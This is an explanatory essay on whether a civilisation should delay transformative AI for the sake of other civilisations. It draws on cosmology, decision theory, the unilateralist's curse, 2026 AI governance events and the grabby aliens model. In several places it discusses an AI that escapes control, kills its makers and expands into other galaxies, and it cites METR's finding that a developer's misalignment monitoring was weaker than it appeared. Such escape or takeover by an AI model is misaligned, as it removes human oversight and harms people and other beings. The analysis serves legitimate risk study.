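# Should a wise civilisation delay transformative AI for the sake of other civilisations?

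## What is the question, and what does one need to know to follow it?

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The most extreme form would be superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Most debate about whether and when to build a superintelligence concerns the people now on Earth and their descendants. A few writers also consider civilisations elsewhere and beings more advanced than any civilisation on Earth, drawing on cosmology, ethics and the theory of rational choice. If a superintelligence could affect such beings, or if they have wishes about it, its builders may have reasons to wait or to hurry that have little to do with their own species.

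Suppose a civilisation can switch on a superintelligence this decade. Several developers are racing to be first, no treaty restrains them, and nobody knows what the AI will do. It could send out probes that build copies of themselves at each star they reach, and over billions of years it could take control of billions of galaxies. It might make something splendid of them, or something that neither its makers nor anybody else would want. Some of those galaxies may already have inhabitants, and others might have had them later. Should the civilisation go ahead anyway?

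A civilisation can launch transformative AI now, delay the launch, or never launch. Launching means creating and releasing an AI so powerful that its creators could not reverse what it does. Delaying means postponing the launch with the intention of launching later, for instance once the developers have reached an agreement or have a tested way of controlling the AI. The last outcome, permanent non-creation, can also come about without a decision, through extinction or lasting stagnation. A launch is final by definition, but a delay can end, and a vow never to launch lasts only as long as later generations keep it. For a long time, then, a civilisation that is waiting may look the same from outside as one that has renounced the technology. For this reason, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, distinguishes a short pause that ends by itself from one that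 makes it more likely that superintelligence is never created.

### Three kinds of others

Other civilisations may share our reachable universe, the region that probes launched from Earth could eventually reach. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even light leaving Earth today will never reach most of the galaxies we can observe. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts the limit at 16.5 billion light-years, as distances stand today. About 20 billion galaxies lie within it, less than 5% of those we can observe. An AI from Earth could reach any civilisation there. It could also meet civilisations from further away if they were expanding too, since the regions that two civilisations could reach by setting out today overlap if their homes are less than 33 billion light-years apart. The forum post *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*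 proposes sending warnings ahead, so that a hostile AI would have less to gain from expanding. However, Bostrom thinks it far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains another civilisation.

Civilisations may also exist so far away that no signal will ever pass between them and us. On Ord's figures, two places more than 62.9 billion light-years apart can never affect each other, however early in the universe's history one of them emits light. Civilisations that far away may still face the same choice and reason about it as we do, and some theories of rational choice imply that this similarity matters to what we should do.

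There could also be beings above us, either simulators running our world on a computer or gods. They would not need probes to reach us. Bostrom counts them as possible members of a "cosmic host", along with the most powerful civilisations and AIs anywhere. The cosmic host is the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of existence.

Most of the literature on how other civilisations bear on the decision to launch transformative AI consists of working papers and forum posts. Bostrom's paper is written in bullet points and labelled a draft, version 0.5. Nobody can test its main claims by observation today, because we cannot see past the cosmic horizon, no simulator has contacted us, and nobody has watched another civilisation decide whether to launch. Parts of the background are better studied, since astronomers measure the geometry of space and philosophers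 have debated the relevant theories of choice for half a century.

### Why the universe may hold other civilisations

The observable universe is a sphere around us with a radius of 46.4 billion light-years, the present distance of the furthest matter whose light could have reached Earth since the Big Bang. Its boundary is a limit on what we can see, like the horizon at sea. Ord writes that cosmologists generally believe the pattern of galaxies continues outside it much as it does inside. How far the pattern continues depends on the shape of space.

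Part of that shape is curvature. A closed space bends back on itself, like the surface of a ball but with one more dimension, and has a finite volume. A flat space obeys Euclid's geometry on the largest scales, and an open space bends the opposite way to a closed one. In their simplest forms, flat and open spaces are both infinite. Astronomers express curvature as a number, Ω<sub>k</sub>, which is zero for flat space, negative for closed space and positive for open space. *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025), which used observations from a microwave telescope in Chile, reports a value of 0.0019 ± 0.0015. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) reports 0.0021 ± 0.0011, combining measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow with data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies and distant gas. Both values are slightly on the open side but compatible with flat space, though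 the DESI value is about two standard deviations from zero.

No measurement of this kind can establish that space is infinite, because a value close to zero is always compatible with a very slight curve. But according to the Chilean data, a closed universe must have a radius of curvature above 343 billion light-years, at 95% confidence. The simplest closed space with that radius has about 1,900 times the volume of the observable universe.

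However, a flat space can also be finite. In some old video games, a ship that leaves the screen on the right comes back on the left. The screen is flat but has no edge, and space could loop back on itself in a similar way. *Cosmic topology. Part Va. Information content of the observable Universe* (2026) describes eighteen possible arrangements of flat space, the simplest of which has no loops and goes on forever in every direction. Cosmologists look for the patterns that loops would leave in the afterglow of the Big Bang. They had found no loops by the time of *Probing the Universe's Topology through a Quantum System?* (2025), but they could not detect one vastly larger than the observable universe. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* argues that horizons limit what observation can ever settle about geometry at the very largest scales.

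A large universe need not contain other civilisations. If space is infinite and matter is spread through it in much the same way everywhere, any chance above zero that a region produces a civilisation gives infinitely many of them. Bostrom relies on this reasoning. In a finite universe, the number depends on how rare civilisations are, which nobody knows. If the universe were 1,900 times the observable volume, with one civilisation per thousand such volumes, there would be about two, including ours.

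Another argument for the same conclusion comes from inflation, a hypothetical burst of extremely fast expansion in the universe's first instants that would explain why space is so nearly flat and so uniform. In *Eternal inflation and its implications*, the physicist Alan Guth argues that once inflation starts, it typically never stops everywhere. It ends in one patch after another while the space between them keeps inflating, and each patch becomes a "pocket universe" like the one we see. There would be infinitely many, and we could observe none of the others.

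In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Joshua Knobe, Ken Olum and Alexander Vilenkin add the premise that a region of space can have only finitely many distinct histories. They conclude that, with infinitely many regions, every history with a nonzero probability happens infinitely often. So there are infinitely many civilisations exactly like ours, and infinitely many that differ from ours in each way the laws of physics allow. The near-copies of our civilisation are the ones that matter for decision theory.

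This idea has a good deal of support among physicists but is far from consensus. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,675 people to an online questionnaire from *Physics Magazine* in 2025. Of these, 50.8% favoured inflation as the explanation of the early universe's uniformity and flatness, compared with 44% at an earlier specialist conference. Asked why the constants of nature permit life, 19.9% chose a multiverse in which observers find themselves only where life is possible, and 26.0% called the constants brute facts. Anyone could answer the questionnaire, so the figures may not represent physicists as a whole. A physicist can also accept inflation without accepting that it goes on for ever.

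### The simulation argument

Bostrom's simulation argument, published in 2003, assumes that a computer running the right program could have experiences like a person's. A technologically mature civilisation could then simulate its own past in detail, including the people, many times over. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that reach technological maturity and choose to run such simulations, and let *N* be the average number of simulated histories each of them runs. There are then *f* × *N* simulated histories for every original one. If one civilisation in a thousand runs a million simulated histories, they outnumber the original histories by a thousand to one.

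Since *N* could be enormous, simulated people fail to be the great majority only if *f* is very close to zero. That could happen because hardly anyone survives long enough or because hardly any of the survivors care to do it. Hence the three propositions that Bostrom (2009), in *The Simulation Argument*, restates, at least one of which must hold if the assumptions do:

- Almost all civilisations at our level of development go extinct before they reach technological maturity.
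- Almost all technologically mature civilisations lose interest in creating simulations of their ancestors.
- Almost all people with our sorts of experiences live in computer simulations.

Bostrom argues that anyone who accepts the last proposition should be very confident that they are living in a simulation. But he stresses in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that the argument doesn't show which of the three propositions is true. It is therefore weaker than an argument that we are simulated, though people often mistake it for one. For example, a reader who finds early extinction quite likely can accept every step and still doubt that there are any simulators.

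### Choosing alongside a near-copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a version in which the other player is the agent's psychological twin. Each knows that the other reasons in the same way, and neither can affect what the other does. The payoffs are in dollars, which stand for whatever the players care about.

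| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | Agent $1,000,000; twin $1,000,000 | Agent $0; twin $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000; twin $0 | Agent $1,000; twin $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, an agent ranks acts by what they cause. She can't affect her twin's choice, so she treats it as fixed. If the twin cooperates, defecting earns her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If the twin defects, defecting earns her $1,000 instead of nothing. Defecting earns her $1,000 more either way, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000.

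An agent who follows evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that she had chosen them. If she learned that she had cooperated, she could be almost certain that her twin had too, which is worth a million dollars to her. So she cooperates, her twin does too, and both end up rich.

The twin need not be perfect. Let *p* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. On the evidential calculation,

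- cooperating is worth *p* × 1,000,000;
- defecting is worth *p* × 1,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,001,000.

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005, just above chance. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers an opponent who matches the agent 90% of the time, a case where cooperating seems prudent. With the payoffs here, cooperating would then be worth $900,000 and defecting $101,000. At 80%, the figure used in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), the values are $800,000 and $201,000. The threshold is low largely because cooperating gives up only $1,000 for a better chance at $1,000,000. Where cooperating costs more or brings less, the agents have to be more alike.

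Many decision theorists maintain that defecting is rational even against a perfect copy, and that cooperators are just lucky in their opponent. They can also point to a case in which evidential reasoning goes wrong. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a certain lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Smoking would then be evidence of cancer without causing it, and an agent who abstained for that reason would give up a pleasure for nothing. Some evidential theorists amend their reasoning so that she can smoke. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, however, the same amendment changes her answer in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a reliable predictor that the philosopher David Lewis showed to be equivalent to the twin dilemma. It seems, then, that she would also have to stop cooperating with her twin.

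Under updateless theories, the agent chooses a whole policy for the situations she might face instead of a single act. These theories too can favour cooperating with the twin. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) classifies Yudkowsky and Soares's own theory as updateless.

None of these calculations depends on how far apart the two rooms are, so the rooms could be in galaxies that will never exchange a signal. This idea underlies evidential cooperation, which means helping distant agents because one's own choice is evidence that similar agents choose the same way. But *p* is much harder to estimate for distant civilisations. The twins are alike by assumption, whereas we have to guess how closely the thinking of a civilisation beyond the horizon resembles ours.

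## Why should a civilisation without coordination or a good plan hold back?

A civilisation has reasons to delay a launch even if it cares only about itself, and concern for others can add to those reasons. No single publication appears to contain the whole argument, so the version below is a reconstruction from several writers, most of whom considered only humanity.

1. A launch is irreversible.
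2. Without coordination, the least cautious of those able to launch settles when it happens and what kind of AI comes out of it.
3. Without a good plan, the AI's values are close to a lottery.
4. Some of the losses from a bad draw fall on others who had no say.
5. Waiting can improve the odds.
6. So a wise civilisation that lacks coordination or a good plan waits.

The closest published argument to this one is Aguirre's *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024). Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, argues that AI better than people at nearly every mental task may be only a few years away and could end in human extinction. He also argues that people can get nearly all the benefits they really want from weaker systems, whose risks good governance could manage, and that governments can enforce a limit. He concludes that nobody should build the stronger kind now, and perhaps not ever. The six steps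 of his argument concern humanity, so none corresponds to premise 4.

The first five premises don't strictly imply the conclusion, because the losses from waiting could outweigh the improvement in the odds. Aguirre's point about weaker systems also fills this gap. If people can have most of the medicine and wealth without superintelligence, they lose much less by waiting. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project, goes further in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, suggesting that the world economy might double every year even during a slowdown. How much other civilisations would lose is a separate and harder question.

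### Weighing the premises

Premise 1 is true by definition, and it makes the choice asymmetric, though less so if delaying transformative AI tends to lead to never creating it, as Bostrom fears. In practice, a developer also may not know beforehand which release will be the irreversible one.

The word "lottery" in premise 3 is too strong if it suggests that every set of values is equally likely. Developers train AIs on human writing and reward the behaviour they like, so the result is probably closer to human values than a random draw would be. But they can't reliably check how close, and a race makes a good result less likely. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, a team in an arms race is under pressure to build whatever can win, even if it is much less good than the team would like and ignores what the other teams want.

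Even a team with perfect control over its AI would need to know what to ask it to do. The computer engineer Wei Dai argues in *The argument from philosophical difficulty* (2019) that deciding how to direct humanity's future means solving many philosophical problems besides safety. People might learn a great deal of philosophy before developing the technology further, or build an AI that can do the philosophy itself. Dai considers these routes and several in between, and finds none easy. His argument makes premise 3 harder to avoid, because a technical breakthrough in controlling AI would not by itself produce a good plan.

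Premise 5 depends on what a civilisation does with the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, says he thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful ones. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a year of delay is most valuable shortly before a launch, but that is also when developers have the most to gain by going ahead while others wait.

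Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 already support delay for a civilisation's own sake. Premise 4 changes who is entitled to take the risk. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone with such a disease today might reasonably accept a dangerous launch for the chance of a cure, and a whole population might vote to accept it. But they can't accept it on behalf of the inhabitants of a planet a billion light-years away, or of beings who come later. Bostrom counts the superintelligences that humans may create among the ways a cosmic host could arise.

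Concern for others also raises the standard for a good plan. An AI that did exactly what its makers wanted might still take their neighbours' galaxies, if its makers wanted those galaxies or had never thought about the neighbours. For the neighbours, such an AI might be no better than one that had escaped control.

However, premise 4 doesn't always favour delay. If the AI would rescue or enrich others, delay would harm them, and they would have had no say in that either. The premise strengthens the case for waiting only if a hasty launch is worse for them than a late one. That seems likely if the alternative to a hasty launch is an AI with more considerate values, but much less clear if the alternative is no AI at all.

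### The unilateralist's curse

Premise 2 can hold even if no developer is greedy or reckless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that a project which any one of several agents can start will go ahead too often, even if all the agents want what is best for everyone.

Suppose that five developers are able to launch, and that a launch would in fact be a disaster. Each developer studies the matter separately and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the launch safe. Each therefore gets it right with probability 0.9, and all five get it right with probability 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. In the remaining 41% of cases, at least one of them launches. With *N* developers who each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the probability of a launch is

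*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

| Number of developers | Each errs with 1% chance | Each errs with 10% chance | Each errs with 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 2% | 19% | 44% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 76% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 94% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | more than 99% |

The group in the model goes wrong even though no member is biased, because its most optimistic member decides for everybody, and the largest overestimate tends to grow with the size of the group. Bostrom and colleagues cite Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who in 1859 had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia, partly for the hunting. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

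The 41% figure depends on the developers' errors being independent, which is doubtful for companies that read the same research and hire one another's staff. If all five always made the same mistake together, the chance of a launch would be only 10%. But developers decide repeatedly. If the five reconsidered every year and their errors were independent each time, there would be ten chances for a mistake in two years, and the probability of a launch would rise to 65%. So a delay that depends on each developer's separate judgement becomes less secure the longer it lasts.

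Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies, one of which is for each agent to judge the project on the assumption that everyone else has decided against it. An agent who reasons this way demands stronger evidence before acting. In their worked example, the true value of a project varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in judging it. A lone agent should act whenever its estimate is above zero. The best threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and to 1 with four.

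The agents could also vote and agree to follow the result, even if some still think the majority is wrong. With five developers and independent errors of 10%, the chance that three or more wrongly favour launching is about 0.9%, compared with a 41% chance that at least one wrongly launches when each acts alone. Requiring unanimity would cut the chance of a wrong launch to one in 100,000, but it would also let a single mistaken sceptic block a safe one. If each developer had a 10% chance of wrongly opposing a safe launch, unanimity would block 41% of safe launches. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and they mention treaties that fail unless every signatory ratifies them.

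It is less obvious who should have a vote. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), describes a case in which three agents can carry out a project and two favour it, but nearly all of the millions it would affect are against it. A vote among only the three would then seem odd. Agents who thought the project was a bad idea may also never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who can act could leave out many who doubt it. This probably applies to AI, since people who think nobody should build a superintelligence seldom start companies to build one.

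Other civilisations are an extreme case of affected outsiders. They can't launch our AI or learn that anyone is voting on it. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a norm that can be followed without communication, which is to act only if you judge that a majority would be in favour. They apply it to a vote among those able to act, but it could in principle cover distant civilisations too. People on Earth would then have to guess what those civilisations want, with almost no evidence.

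The 2013 version also raises a historical objection to its own argument. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. If Galileo had deferred to the majority, he would have stopped defending the view that the Earth goes round the Sun. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies were so conformist that a greater willingness to act alone did some good. In any case, the record seems a poor guide to launching a superintelligence, because nobody could undo the launch, whereas astronomers could have gone back to the old theory if Galileo had been wrong.

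The curse is only half of the coordination problem. In a race, every developer may agree that a launch would be dangerous, and one may still launch because it would rather be first than second. Thinking more carefully about disagreement won't help in a race, because the developers already agree about the danger. They need a deal to hold back and a way to check that everyone is keeping it.

### Is today's world coordinated?

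A civilisation would be coordinated if everyone able to launch had accepted the same procedure for deciding whether to do so, and if each of them could find out about a breach early enough to prevent a launch. A common wish to be careful would not be enough. The procedure would also have to be able to approve a launch, because a ban that nobody could ever lift would amount to a decision never to launch.

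The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026, describes what this might look like. The American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Axios' *First look* reports that companies in several countries would move slowly towards superintelligence under a "verified slowdown". They would be open about everything except their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that outsiders could check their work.

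That would satisfy most of the test, though the AI Futures Project calls its scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even if people probably wouldn't listen.

Events in autumn 2026 supported that doubt. In September, Amodei proposed that companies should first give independent evaluators access like an employee's, that developers in democracies should then agree on standards and limits, and that governments should finally seek a worldwide arrangement. According to the commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. President Trump refused a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

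On 29 September, senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers of control: monitoring inside the company, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and a committee of the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, and no Chinese developer signed.

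Anthropic's policy shows the difficulty for a single developer. The company had promised to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the new version as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. The policy lists what Anthropic will do alone and, separately, what it would like every developer to be required to do.

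Mowshowitz infers from the two lists that if the measures for everybody are what safety requires, a company that does less is presumably not doing enough. According to his *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility and points to several costly things that the company has done anyway. For instance, it had a new class of models in February but held back their general release until June while it strengthened the safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. This was real restraint, but the company is free to give it up, so it does little to assure other developers that they can safely hold back too.

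By this test, the world in late 2026 is not coordinated. The developers share a vocabulary and some goodwill, but the two governments that matter most have no agreement to slow down.

### Does anybody have a good plan?

Coordination would not be enough without a plan. The companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page called *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*. The page likens a worldwide AI project to a collaboration of alchemists, who can't turn lead into gold however well they work together. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build smarter-than-human AI eventually, but they think nobody knows how to do it safely. In the meantime, they recommend research into making adult humans more intelligent.

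They also doubt that an international project would keep refusing to launch. The operators at Chernobyl went ahead with their test in 1986 after attempts in 1982, 1984 and 1985. NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on its last flight after three postponements in quick succession. Two accidents prove little about institutions in general, but they are a reason to settle the conditions for a launch before anyone has spent years waiting for it.

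A good plan would include a method of giving an AI the values its developers intend, and evidence that the method will keep working for AIs more capable than any they have tested. The developers would also need to have decided which values to give it, including how it should treat any others it meets, and to have said in advance which test results would lead them to stop the launch. Outsiders should be able to check the evidence, because the people who most want to launch are poor judges of whether it is safe.

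The best public evidence on how close a leading developer comes to this is a 20 October 2026 review by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic had stated that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning their pursuit of aims their developers did not intend, was low. The company had previously called the risk very low, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes, and raised the rating in August.

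METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, and much less because of their safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it had seemed. In May, METR (2026) had already found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

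METR's reason for agreeing matters more here than the agreement itself. If a model is safe because it is weak, its safety offers little assurance about a superintelligence. Models may also not stay weak for long. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses another METR study, which estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times, but METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

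No developer seems better placed to choose values. *AI 2040* expects that people will hand most of the remaining philosophical problems to AIs at the end of its ten-year delay. In the Alignment Forum discussion of the plan, a co-author conceded that making AIs good enough at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully. So there is a gap at the point that would matter most to other civilisations, even in a plan that assumes far more time than anyone now has.

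Developers do have plans, which include tests, monitoring and some outside reviewers. METR could write its criticism only because Anthropic had given it access. But no developer has a plan that anyone has good reason to trust for a launch.

### Whom could the advice address?

A civilisation that can't coordinate can't decide to wait, because its members decide separately and none of them alone determines the outcome. If it became able to hold everyone back, it would by then have much of the coordination it had lacked, and that lack was the reason to wait. The advice to wait therefore seems to apply mainly to civilisations that can't follow it.

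That is too quick, because agreeing to stop is easier than agreeing on what to build. Two armies can keep a ceasefire for decades without settling where the border should run. Likewise, rival states might hold back their developers without a shared plan for what a superintelligence should do. Aguirre points to human cloning and advanced bioweapons as technologies that humanity could have pursued further but did not. The historian Michael Bess is less hopeful in *Plan B for Strong AI* (2020). He would welcome the collective wisdom to keep postponing strong AI until it is safe, but he thinks the historical record gives us no reason to expect it.

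Suppose, then, that the advice is for one developer. If one of the five developers in the earlier example drops out, the chance that somebody launches by mistake falls from 41% to 34%. But the developer who listens to such advice is likely to be the most careful. If it had a 2% chance of making the mistake and the other four each had a 10% chance, its withdrawal would lower the overall chance by just over one percentage point.

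Its restraint could even do harm if a worse developer launched instead. Say that the careful developer's AI would turn out well with a probability of 50%, a rival's with 30%, and an AI launched after a proper delay with 70%. Let *r* be the chance that the rival launches anyway when the careful developer holds back, and assume that otherwise the proper delay follows. Holding back then gives a probability of

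0.3*r* + 0.7(1 − *r*)

that things turn out well. This is higher than 50% only if *r* is below one half. If the rival's AI were nearly as good, at 45%, holding back would be better for any *r* below 0.8. The figures are invented, but they show what the dispute is about: how likely the rival is to go ahead, and how much worse its AI would be.

Developers tend to think that their rivals' AI would be much worse, which gives them a reason to hurry, but they can't all be right. Concern for other civilisations makes this reason weaker still. Whether an American or a Chinese company launches first may matter enormously to people on Earth, but the two AIs might be almost equally good or bad for the inhabitants of a distant galaxy, unless one of the developers had given more thought to how its AI should treat other civilisations.

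Amodei gives a more subtle reason for staying in front. He argues that a company at the frontier can show that careful practices are possible, and that its competitors then copy them. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company which races to set an example also makes the others race, and that it could set the example from second place. There is also a conflict of interest, because the company proposing to pace the industry is the one currently winning the race, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

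A lead does give a developer some room to wait. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called this a very substantial delay because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. They are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers.

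Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is his estimate of what alignment research needs. No American developer is that far ahead of the next, and the American industry as a whole leads China by at most about a year, which is only half the time needed if two years is the right figure. Restraint by one developer can therefore allow weeks or months of useful work, but that probably isn't enough to produce a good plan.

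A state can do more, because it can bind every developer on its territory. Amodei wants the United States to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligence. Amodei rejects a full stop, partly because he thinks that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. Bostrom and colleagues foresaw this kind of difficulty in 2013. They argued that without international law, national laws only move the unilateralist's curse from developers to states, and the state that thinks best of a project is the most likely to allow it.

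So only states bound by a treaty could follow the advice in full. The treaty would need to include every state able to launch transformative AI, which for now means at least the United States and China. Aguirre proposes limiting the computing power that anyone may use to train and run an AI, with security features in the hardware to verify compliance. Each state would then have less reason to fear that another would get ahead while it waited.

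Developers and states can still act on the advice before there is a treaty, by making their restraint conditional. A developer that would gain nothing by stopping alone can promise to stop when its rivals verifiably do, and a state can make the same offer to other states. Such a promise does the promiser little harm if nobody takes it up, and it lowers *r* if somebody does, since a rival that wanted to wait would no longer have to wait alone. Evaluators inside the companies would also help, because they could confirm that a developer was keeping its word. Anthropic has committed to admitting them, and OpenAI has announced that it will follow. Anthropic's list of rules for the whole industry comes close to a conditional promise, but the company has not bound itself to obey those rules once others do.

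## What would a launch do to civilisations within reach, and what does waiting cost?

One argument for delay was that a bad launch would also hurt other civilisations that had no say in it. How much this adds to the case for delay depends on whether an AI from Earth could reach any of them and what it would do to them. Waiting also has drawbacks, which depend partly on other civilisations too.

### How an expanding AI affects its neighbours

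An AI that spreads from star to star takes matter and energy that others could have used, even if it isn't hostile. Tristan Cook, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, thinks many civilisations with quite different aims would choose to expand, because nearly any aim is easier to achieve with more resources. He adds that an AI might destroy the civilisation that made it and then expand.

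A neighbouring civilisation that was also expanding would lose the galaxies that Earth's AI reached first, and one that had stayed on its home planet might lose that planet. Other civilisations would never arise because the AI had already taken the worlds where they would have evolved. This last group could be the largest, but philosophers disagree about whether preventing someone's existence wrongs anybody.

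Two expanding AIs might also fight when they met. The risk depends largely on whether attack or defence is easier over such distances. An invader would have little reason to attack if the defender could burn its own resources faster than the invader could seize them, but an AI that expected an attack might strike first. Cook's forum version of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* includes a toy model in which war is on average a net loss of resources for everyone involved.

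Some dangers could travel further than any army. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it isn't, a violent enough event might tip one spot into a more stable state, and the change would spread outwards at about the speed of light, destroying everything in its way. This is called vacuum decay. Nobody could see it coming, because its light would arrive at practically the same moment. Cook notes that his model can treat a civilisation that triggers vacuum decay as an expanding one. Other suggested dangers are self-replicating weapons, and signals with instructions for building a copy of a hostile AI, which a curious civilisation might follow.

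All of these are speculative, and vacuum decay may be impossible to trigger. But Ord has pointed out that if such a danger is real, expansion multiplies the places where it can start. Suppose an AI settles 100 billion star systems, and each has one chance in 100 billion per century of setting off a vacuum decay. If the systems act independently, there is a 63% chance per century that at least one of them does so. As with the unilateralist's curse, this figure assumes independence. If one AI runs every system in the same way, the risk need not grow with the number of systems. An AI with good judgement might even stop others from running such experiments.

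### The grabby aliens model

Nobody has seen an alien civilisation, but Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that expanding civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Their argument starts from the question of why humans appeared so early.

Life probably has to pass several "hard steps" before it produces a civilisation. A step is hard if it would take, on average, much longer than the planet stays habitable. If there are *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time *T* is proportional to *T*<sup>*n*</sup>. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most stars outlast the Sun, and some last about two thousand times as long, so we would expect nearly all civilisations to arise in the distant future, on planets of long-lived stars.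 Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear later than today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

Hanson and colleagues propose that some civilisations, which they call "grabby", expand fast, last indefinitely and prevent others like us from arising in the space they hold. If grabby civilisations are going to fill the universe, civilisations like ours can only arise early, before the space is taken, so our early date is no longer surprising.

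The model has only three unknowns, which its inventors estimate as follows.

- **The number of hard steps.** Earth has roughly 1.1 billion years left in which complex life can survive, and life took about 0.4 billion years to appear. If *e* hard steps have happened on Earth, each interval of this kind should average 5.4/(*e* + 1) billion years. The first interval then implies about 4 steps and the second about 12. Hanson and colleagues take a power of 6 as their middle estimate and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.
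- **How often grabby civilisations arise.** Humanity might become grabby within the next ten million years. Hanson and colleagues therefore treat today's date as a typical birth date for a grabby civilisation, whether or not our descendants choose to expand.
- **How fast they expand.** If they expanded slowly, the regions they hold would look larger than the full moon in our sky. If they expand at nearly the speed of light, they arrive soon after the first light from them does, and few observers ever live in the interval between. We see nothing, so Hanson and colleagues infer that they expand at more than half the speed of light.

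On these figures, our descendants could meet a grabby civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and each such civilisation would end up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are reachable. He may count slightly differently, but even 30 million is only about 0.15% of that total, so others would settle almost all of our reachable universe whatever we did.

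The neighbours in this model can mostly protect themselves, since they have been expanding for millions of years. Quiet civilisations, which stay at home, would be more vulnerable, but there are probably none nearby. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if each quiet civilisation lasts a million years, we should expect even one to be active in our galaxy now only if they outnumber grabby civilisations by more than ten million to one. So the first victims of a bad launch, if there are any, would probably be in other galaxies, and many may not have evolved yet.

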